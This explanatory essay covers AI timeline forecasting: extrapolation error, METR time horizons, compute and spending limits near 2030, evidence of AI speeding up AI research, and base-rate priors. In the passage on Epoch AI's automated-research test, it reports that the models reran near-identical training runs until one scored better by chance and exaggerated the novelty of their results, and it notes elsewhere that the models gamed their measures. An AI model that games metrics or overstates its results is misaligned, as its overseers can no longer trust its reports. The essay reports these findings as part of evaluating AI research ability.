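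The choice of technologies may have made the results look somewhat better. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. But the remaining 53 include several whose trend broke partway through, and the measured errors already include the effect of those breaks.

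Changing the explanatory variable may not reduce forecast errors much. Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond use, relates a technology's cost to time, whereas Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually have errors of the same sign and similar size. AI forecasts may have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues suggest that confidence should rise when independent trends in computation, benchmarks and task length agree, but those trends may share causes, in which case one change could disrupt them all.

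### Noise around the trend and doubt about the trend

Even the pessimistic version of the formula does not produce ranges as wide as those forecasters give. Eli Lifland's 80% interval for the full automation of coding, for example, ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Most of that width must come from doubt about whether the trend will continue, how far it has to go, and whether it measures the right thing, rather than from noise around the trend.

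If the underlying process stays the same, each extra year of data makes the estimated rate more accurate. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from 4 years to 16. But more data from the same period does much less to show whether the process itself will change. Sarma and colleagues likewise point out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

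A change of trend can cause a much larger error than all the noise in the example. Suppose progress continues at three doublings a year for four years and then slows to one. After 15 years the measure will have doubled 23 times instead of 45. It would take 37 years instead of 15 to reach a threshold 45 doublings away. That is a delay of 22 years, compared with a typical error of about two years from noise.

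Trends in AI do change this much. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, less than half the pace since September 2024. Adding 6 points a year to the 137 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored that month gives about 150 for November 2026. The actual record is 24 points higher, a gap equal to four years of progress at the old rate.

The data make it hard to tell which trend AI is on. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to four measures of capability, then tested each curve on results it had held back. On three measures, a pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Several curves that accelerate continuously did almost as well. On the fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration.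 These tests reached at most 12 months ahead, so they provide little evidence about which curve would be most accurate over five years.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fitted four differently shaped curves to METR's data. All four matched past results about equally well, but their forecasts diverge quickly. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches two time horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals.

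| Shape of the trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

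For steady doubling, the interval reflects noise around a single trend and widens from 14 months to 28 as the threshold moves further away. The gap between the average dates for steady doubling and the quadratic grows from 10 months to 31, and the curve that levels off has almost no arrival date. The post's author adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as exactly known.

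Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that progress is levelling off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, had passed in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could not have been far above four and a half hours. Malo and colleagues report an estimate of 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026, which is beyond the range METR considers reliable but also far above that ceiling.

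Ge and colleagues make a better argument with their second model, which multiplies separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially while new techniques take over from old ones, and that it flattens when the last technique reaches its limit. Progress can therefore look smooth even if it depends on continued breakthroughs. Their fit put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. METR's November results show no sign of the slowdown that should follow, but they don't rule out a later one.

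Whether a trend appears to have changed can also depend on how the ability is measured. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments and reports the results as a compute multiplier and a performance multiplier. For each measure, it compares a single trend line with two separate lines, trying every possible break date. The compute multiplier had a clear break in December 2025. The performance multiplier's most likely break was on the same date, but a result that strong would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the paper kept a single trend for that measure.

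### An unknown threshold and an imperfect measure

Even a perfectly steady trend would not give a date without a threshold, and nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. The Bayesian reanalysis includes 125 years as one possible answer, while a forecaster who thinks a month is enough would set the threshold 10.5 doublings lower. That difference shifts the forecast date by three and a half years if the time horizon doubles three times a year, and by more than ten years if it doubles once a year. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore matters more if progress slows, although it does not itself grow as the forecast reaches further ahead.

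There may also be no finite time horizon that marks the arrival of AGI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that an AGI could have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If so, time horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some point before AGI arrives, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time would predict AGI too late.

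Measurement errors can cause larger errors in a forecast as it reaches further ahead. METR (2026) gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Farmer and Lafond's method estimates the drift from only the first and last points of the record. If the last measurement is one doubling too high, a five-year record gives a rate that is too high by 0.2 doublings a year. The forecast for 15 years ahead is then four doublings too high, one from the starting point and three from the rate. Fitting a line to many models makes the forecast less sensitive to an error in any one measurement, but it does not correct an error that all the measurements share.

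The measurements may share faults because so much of the evidence comes from one source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled 71 quantitative results on AI progress, 52 of them from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa also compared seven models that METR had tested on both the old and new versions of its tasks. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A rate of three doublings a year would therefore become 3.6 just because the test changed. Over 15 years the difference would be nine doublings, more than the 6.2 that the formula attributes to noise. Seven models are too few to estimate this effect precisely, and it may be much smaller.

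Analysts can also disagree about how to interpret the existing data. Comments on the Bayesian reanalysis list METR's 80% horizon for what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5 as 42 minutes. The reanalysis gives about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, since some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. A statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. The gap between 5 and 110 minutes is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at three doublings a year.

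### Why arrival dates are skewed late

Suppose that a threshold is 12 doublings away and progress might run at two, three or four doublings a year. The rates are evenly spaced, but the arrival times are not:

| Doublings a year | Years to make 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 |

If progress at the central rate would reach a threshold in four years, going one step faster would take three years, one step slower would take six, and two steps slower would take twelve. The delays grow because arrival time is the distance divided by the rate, so each equal reduction in the rate adds more time than the last. If progress stops before the threshold in some scenarios, those scenarios have no arrival date and an average across all of them is meaningless. This is one reason forecasters prefer to report medians.

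The skew appears in the reanalysis of METR's data. Under the quadratic trend, the 95% interval for the date of reaching a 125-year horizon begins 17 months before the average date and ends 27 months after it. Under steady doubling, the interval is almost symmetrical, beginning 13 months before the average date and ending 15 months after it.

Noise in the current trend does not by itself create a long late tail. Malo and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 129 days, with a nearly symmetrical interval of 102 to 154 days. At those rates, twelve doublings would take between 3.4 and 5.1 years, with a central estimate of 4.2. To get an arrival date decades after the median, a forecaster has to give real weight to progress much slower than any in the recent record. The late end of Lifland's interval mostly reflects the possibility of such a slowdown.

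### Yes-or-no questions and scores with a ceiling

In the forecasts discussed so far, uncertainty grows without limit because the number of possible doublings has no upper bound. Uncertainty is limited when a question has only two answers, such as whether AI will have reached a threshold by a given date. If the probability of yes is p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

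Take the earlier example again, with a threshold 12 doublings away. The formula gives these chances of having reached it:

| Years ahead | Error in the level, in doublings | Chance that AI is at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 6 | 2.9 | 98% |

Between the fourth year and the sixth, the forecaster becomes less certain about how capable AI will be but much more certain that it will have passed this threshold, because the expected capability moves away from the threshold faster than the forecast error grows.

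Doubt about the trend slows this process and can prevent it from reaching certainty. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AI never reaches the threshold can't give more than a 90% chance that it does so by any date, however distant. In the first section's invented forecast, uncertainty about whether AI will have reached the threshold peaks in 2035, the median year. It is lower for 2100, when the forecast gives a 90% chance, than for 2028, when it gives 15%. Someone making that forecast can still have almost no idea what AI will be like in 2100.

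*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) found a similar contrast by asking AI models to forecast events in a simulated world. When the forecast horizon grew sevenfold, from 30 turns to 210, the average error on numerical quantities grew 4.8-fold. Shocks alone would have made it grow about 2.6-fold (the square root of seven), and a constant error in the rate would have made it grow sevenfold. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) rose only from 0.205 to 0.264, with a peak of 0.287 in between. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 at any horizon, but the models were overconfident enough to score worse than that at the peak.

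Benchmark scores have a ceiling too. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts scores with S-curves that flatten at that ceiling. On such a curve, the same error in underlying ability changes the predicted score less as the score nears the top. If the error is one unit of log-odds in either direction, a forecast of 50% has a range of 27% to 73%, a forecast of 95% has a range of about 87% to 98%, and a forecast of 99% has a range of about 97% to 99.6%.

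This works only if the forecaster uses the right ceiling for test scores. Faulty questions can lower the ceiling below 100%, and some tests have no natural maximum. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues had to rely on the test designers' estimate of the best achievable score, 1.67.

When AI models already get nearly everything right on a test, we can forecast future scores confidently, but we learn little from those scores about how capable future models will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of WinoGrande, an older test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right. The best AI of 2030 will almost certainly do the same.

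## Why might the pace of AI progress change around 2030?

Near-term forecasts extend trends that depend on companies adding computing power and researchers very quickly. In the October 2026 revision of his 80,000 Hours article on AGI, Benjamin Todd argues that this growth can't continue at current rates much beyond 2030. The total computing power available for training and running AI now triples every year. If AGI requires a certain amount of computing and research, companies are most likely to reach that amount while both are growing fastest. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, its chance of arriving in any given year falls.

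A simple version of the argument is based on computing power alone. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much more computing power AGI needs and gives every further tenfold increase the same chance of being enough. On a logarithmic scale, threefold growth in a year covers 48% of a tenfold increase, while 1.5-fold growth covers 18%. Slowing from threefold to 1.5-fold growth would cut the yearly chance of reaching AGI by roughly 60%. The real effect should be smaller, because better algorithms also contribute to progress.

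### Spending

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) bases its forecast on the cost of training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The company's Abilene site, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, has about 160 times as much computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys improves about 1.4-fold a year, which explains part of this growth. Most of the rest came from higher spending. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably impossible unless AI has become far more capable by then.

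Once spending stops rising, the computation in the largest training runs grows only as fast as the price of computing falls. From 2022 to 2028, it would have grown about 2,000-fold. If it then grew 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until around 2050.

A commenter on the post expects a milder slowdown, in which chip production keeps growing 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold a year. Computing would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Chipmakers could also cut their prices as demand growth slows. Nesov replies that profit margins make up at most about 60% of a training system's cost, so eliminating them would save less than three of the 22 years.

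Nesov was writing in spring 2025. Frontier AI revenue has since grown to about $100 billion a year, so a $140 billion system now looks much less far-fetched. Todd estimates that a further hundredfold increase in training computation after 2028 would require trillions of dollars, an investment comparable to the railways of the industrial revolution. AI companies might be able to afford it if their revenue also reached trillions. At recent growth rates of three- to 5.5-fold a year, revenue would pass $1 trillion in 2028.

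### Chips, electricity and data

Chip production takes time to expand, even with more money. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently, it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones, so AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by taking a larger share of that capacity. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take about half. Once that share doubles, further growth would depend on how quickly TSMC can build new factories.

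Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines for the most advanced chips. Todd thinks that ASML, even at maximum output, might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which Todd rounds to 50%. The commenter on Nesov's post reached the same total by assuming 30% growth in production and 20% in efficiency, so the agreement is partly luck.

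Electricity could also become scarce. Even if sales of AI chips stay at their current level, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. A RAND report projects that AI will need 117 gigawatts in 2028, or 8.4% of US supply, while other forecasts for that year range from 3.5% to 5%. The United States has expanded its power supply on this scale before, but permits and a shortage of skilled workers could delay new plants. Power is probably an easier limit to overcome than lithography, because it makes up a small part of the cost of running AI and companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

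Nesov also argues that training text could run short. Many leading models are sparse, which means they use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Sparse models need several times more training text than others to make the best use of their computation. A very sparse model trained on the largest system of 2026 would ideally use about 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but the largest datasets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 held about 40 trillion. Repeating that text five times would work nearly as well as having 200 trillion different tokens, which is half the ideal amount. A model trained on the $140 billion system would need 1,400 trillion tokens, and Nesov doubts that repetition could make up the shortfall.

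Reinforcement learning has eased this problem because developers can train the next model on the current one's correct solutions. Nesov suspected that such training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. In one set of experiments, a reasoning model did better than its base model when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base model overtook it at between 8 and 400 attempts. If this held generally, the base model would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve. The many open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are strong evidence against a limit that tight in mathematics, since a base model would be very unlikely to find such proofs in a few hundred tries. There is less evidence about fields where programs cannot check the answers.

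### Researchers

As researchers make the easier discoveries, the remaining ones take more work. Keeping algorithmic progress steady therefore requires a research workforce that grows exponentially. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. Two more tenfold increases at the same pace would bring it to 300,000 by around 2033. Many of these employees would not be researchers, and nobody has a good count of the people who advance AI capabilities. But any workforce that must double every one to three years will eventually run out of qualified people. Todd expects growth to continue until the end of the decade and to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can replace researchers by then.

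Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. A commenter on Nesov's post guesses that if companies stopped hiring and stopped adding computing power, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies also take time to learn how to use much larger systems. If growth in computing power slows sharply by 2029, the commenter expects the slowdown in progress to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

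### How long a slowdown would delay progress

At threefold growth a year, computing increases ninefold in two years. At 1.5-fold growth, the same increase takes

ln 9 / ln 1.5 = 5.4 years.

Todd's own estimate is that progress that used to take two years would take three to five. This estimate is lower because it covers AI progress as a whole, and algorithms would keep improving while growth in computing slowed. If computing and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, effective compute now grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold in two years. The table shows how long that 81-fold increase would take at other growth rates.

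| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time for 81-fold growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.25-fold | 7 years |

The lower end of Todd's range therefore corresponds to a slowdown in chips alone, and the upper end to algorithmic progress also slowing by more than half. If workforce growth drops sharply as well, 80,000 Hours puts the time at five to seven years. At the slow end of that estimate, algorithmic efficiency would improve by only about 25% a year. Even at the slowest rate in the table, effective compute would grow more than 500-fold in the 2030s, so none of these cases comes close to a halt.

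### Todd's odds and the yearly chance

Todd describes three scenarios. In the fast one, transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In the medium one, progress begins to slow around 2029, but AI is close enough by then for automated coding to arrive in the early 2030s. In the long one, AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but still can't do the open-ended work that would transform the economy, so the world looks fairly normal for decades. The researcher Ege Erdil is among those who expect a longer wait. Todd's very rough estimates are 40% for the fast scenario, 30% for the medium one (before 2036), and 30% for everything else, assuming no major pause.

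These odds can be turned into yearly chances once the fast scenario has an end date, which Todd does not specify. If "fast" means before 2030, it covers the 3.25 years from October 2026 to the end of 2029, and the medium scenario covers the six years after that:

(1 − h)^3.25 = 0.60, so h = 14.5%

(1 − h)^6 = 0.30 / 0.60, so h = 10.9%

The yearly chance falls by only about a quarter, which is less dramatic than the claim that the next few years are crucial. It also depends heavily on the assumed end date:

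| "Fast" means by the end of | Yearly chance until then | Yearly chance from then until the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 9% |
| 2029 | 14.5% | 11% |
| 2030 | 11% | 13% |

The odds are too rough to show that the yearly chance peaks before 2030. With the boundary at the end of 2030, the yearly chance rises slightly. Small changes in the odds matter just as much. If "fast" means before 2030 but ten percentage points move from the fast scenario to the medium one, the yearly chance rises from 10% to 13%. Todd says the figures can easily shift by 25 points from one day to the next.

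The argument still implies something like a modest fall. If growth in computing slows to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms keep improving at the same pace, effective compute grows about a third more slowly on a logarithmic scale. With the same chance of success for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the yearly chance would drop from 14.5% to about 10%. Progress would also slow later than computing does, which would keep the early 2030s relatively productive.

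Most of the decline would then come after 2035. Todd leaves a 30% chance for that period, and if half of that were spread over its first twenty years, the yearly chance would be 3.4%. A forecaster who accepts the argument should therefore expect a gradual decline through the 2030s and 2040s rather than treat 2030 as a deadline.

### METR's evidence of a research feedback loop

AI might speed up its own development before these limits slow it down. The most detailed evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks,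 training computation, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, applies to well-specified tasks. The main public measurement behind it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

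When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of models also matters because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Results from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much harder to dismiss.

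METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, although it thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

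Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. As a result, the public evidence for acceleration is mainly one company's index, and readers have to rely mainly on METR's judgement that AI is the cause.

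### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of progress would require algorithmic progress to more than double if growth in computing stayed the same. If computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. If computing still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

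Researchers also need experiments to improve algorithms. Cotra uses a simple economic model (Cobb–Douglas) that weights labour and computing for experiments equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling output with the same computing therefore takes nine times as much labour, or about four to nine times allowing for uncertainty. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra arrives at a speed-up of around tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

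This calculation is sensitive to the equal weighting. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of 50%, tripling output would require about five times as much work instead of nine times. The staff's reports provide only limited support, because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also warn that such reports may be too optimistic. They estimate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Under even the most aggressive version of their model from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They have all since moved their forecasts earlier.

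A speed-up of this size could outweigh the slowdown in chips. If computing grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year to keep effective compute growing ninefold. That is about 1.6 times their historical pace, well below the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra infers for Anthropic. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the feedback loop could compensate, because slower growth in computing would also mean researchers could run fewer experiments. Cotra's estimate also covers only one company over one year, when computing was still growing fast.

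### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment.

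Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported in November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, but its index may have been too slow to register a speed-up that had just begun. Alternatively, DeepMind's AI may save a lot of work, but on tasks that were not holding back its research.

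OpenAI is also tracking how much coding agents speed up its work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use, the number of experiments and the company's own version of the capabilities index, and describes the agents' performance as uneven.

Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, in which AI had to carry out a research project on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results.

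On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this and excluding improvements outside the scope of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work. A person would have had to check everything, which reduces the time saved.

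The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the known method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. The main difficulty for these models was making a known idea work.

Epoch AI's results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's researchers choose the projects, notice exaggerated results and abandon failures, while AI does much of the work in between. A lab could double its pace this way even if none of its models could replace a researcher. The test also covers only one invention, and both models that took it without prior knowledge now have stronger successors. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that AI can already keep the feedback loop going without people. Until it can do so, a shortage of good researchers will slow progress.

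One dispute is whether AI companies can train models to do research as effectively as they have trained them to do mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that they can because AI research has many results that a computer can check. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others include how quickly an AI learns an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that models cannot game and creating the data and practice environments behind those measures.

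Patel responds that people with no expertise beyond machine learning already do much of this work. A study that Patel commissioned compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the initial stage in which models learn to predict text) than better designs did. It also found that most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic data. This answers part of Wu's objection, but it doesn't show that AI can choose good measures by itself, and the models in Epoch AI's test gamed their measures.

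### New methods and more money

Even without a feedback loop, researchers may find new ways to make progress. Progress from pretraining appeared to be slowing in 2024, just before training models to reason produced rapid gains. 80,000 Hours says that a new source of progress like this has appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances, such as deep learning itself, about once a decade. It expects at least one more by 2030. Candidates include methods that would let models learn from less data or keep learning after training. But researchers found the earlier methods while computing and staff were growing rapidly. If growth in both slows, new methods may come less often, so this record is weaker evidence for the 2030s than for the next few years.

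Higher revenue could relieve some of the shortages. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in factories and equipment over the past five years. An industry earning trillions could pay for much more, and it could outbid other users for electricity. Expanding the supply of lithography machines would take longer, so money would be more likely to shorten a slowdown than prevent it. Revenue may also fall short if AI remains unreliable at open-ended work, because companies will eventually finish automating the tasks it can do, and cheap open models will reduce profits just as the next expansion becomes most expensive.

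A war could interrupt the supply of chips much more suddenly. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Research could continue for a while on existing chips, and new factories in the United States might restore supply within a couple of years.

### Deliberate slowdown

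Companies or governments could also choose to slow down. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic included that date, and its findings show how fast the company was moving at the time.

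Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had passed its early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the models of that time posed a low risk of catastrophe. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

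Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

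The delay will probably have very little effect on the overall pace of AI. In a December response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week pretraining delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A small effect is unsurprising because the company's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

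A coordinated pause could have a much larger effect, so the main forecasts exclude it. Todd assumes no major pause, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Readers who think such a pause is likely would need to adjust the numbers. If there is a 25% chance of a pause that prevents transformative AI before 2030, Todd's 40% for the fast scenario becomes 30%, and the yearly chance before 2030 drops from 14.5% to 10.4%. A temporary pause would also move some of the lost probability into the 2030s. If companies kept building data centres during the pause, they would restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped, and progress could be unusually fast for a few years afterwards.

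## What can guide a forecast for the decades after current trends end?

Forecasters cannot count on today's growth in computing, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete to continue beyond the early 2030s. After that, they have to use weaker evidence, such as how long researchers have worked on AGI without success, how much computation a brain performs, and how many human abilities AI still lacks. This evidence cannot give a precise date for AGI, but it can help forecasters decide how much probability to put on later decades.

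### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest method uses only the fact that AI research began as a field in 1956 and had not produced AGI by the end of 2026. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far.

Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and suppose that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of N failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all those values:

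∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1 / (N + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of N + k failures in a row is 1 / (N + k + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next k years also fail, given that N years already have:

P(no AGI in the next k years) = (N + 1) / (N + 1 + k)

With N = 70, the chance of AGI is 5% in the next four years (1 − 71/75), 25% by 2050 (1 − 71/95) and 51% by 2100 (1 − 71/145).

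The yearly chance of AGI is 1 / (N + 2), which is 1.4% for 2027. If AGI has still not arrived, the chance falls to 1.0% for 2051 and 0.7% for 2101. It falls because each failed year makes high values of p less likely, not because the model assumes the task gets harder. The median wait is always one year longer than the time already spent, so it is now 71 years. The chance that AGI has arrived takes more than 600 years to reach 90%, and the average wait is infinite.

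Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows that this calculation starts from unrealistically high probabilities. In 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, changing to 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. After 70 years the unit hardly matters, since monthly trials also give about 5% for the next four years, but the high starting probabilities still inflate today's estimates.

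### Semi-informative priors

Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a lower figure based on how long other ambitious projects have taken. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, one version of the method gives a yearly chance of 1 / (X + n) after n failures. Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2. Davidson prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate. Updating the calculation to the end of 2026 gives:

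| Chance in the first year | AGI within 4 years | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5% | 25% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 12% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

The starting estimate of the yearly chance of AGI matters far more than the record of failure. If the estimate starts at 1/300, seventy failed years lower it only to 1/370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely this century therefore needs a reason to think it was extremely hard from the beginning, and cannot rely mainly on its absence so far.

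Choosing the starting value takes a lot of judgement. One of Davidson's comparisons is with 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Under this method, a 1/76 chance of success in the first year gives the same median. Those cases alone would therefore suggest a value above Davidson's preferred range, but the list leaves out projects that never succeeded.

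Davidson also counts trials by research effort and computation, as well as by years. Each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems, is then one trial. Both were growing quickly, so the next few years would contain many trials. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting computation. When growth in these inputs slows, there are fewer trials each year, and the yearly chance of AGI falls faster than it does under Laplace's rule.

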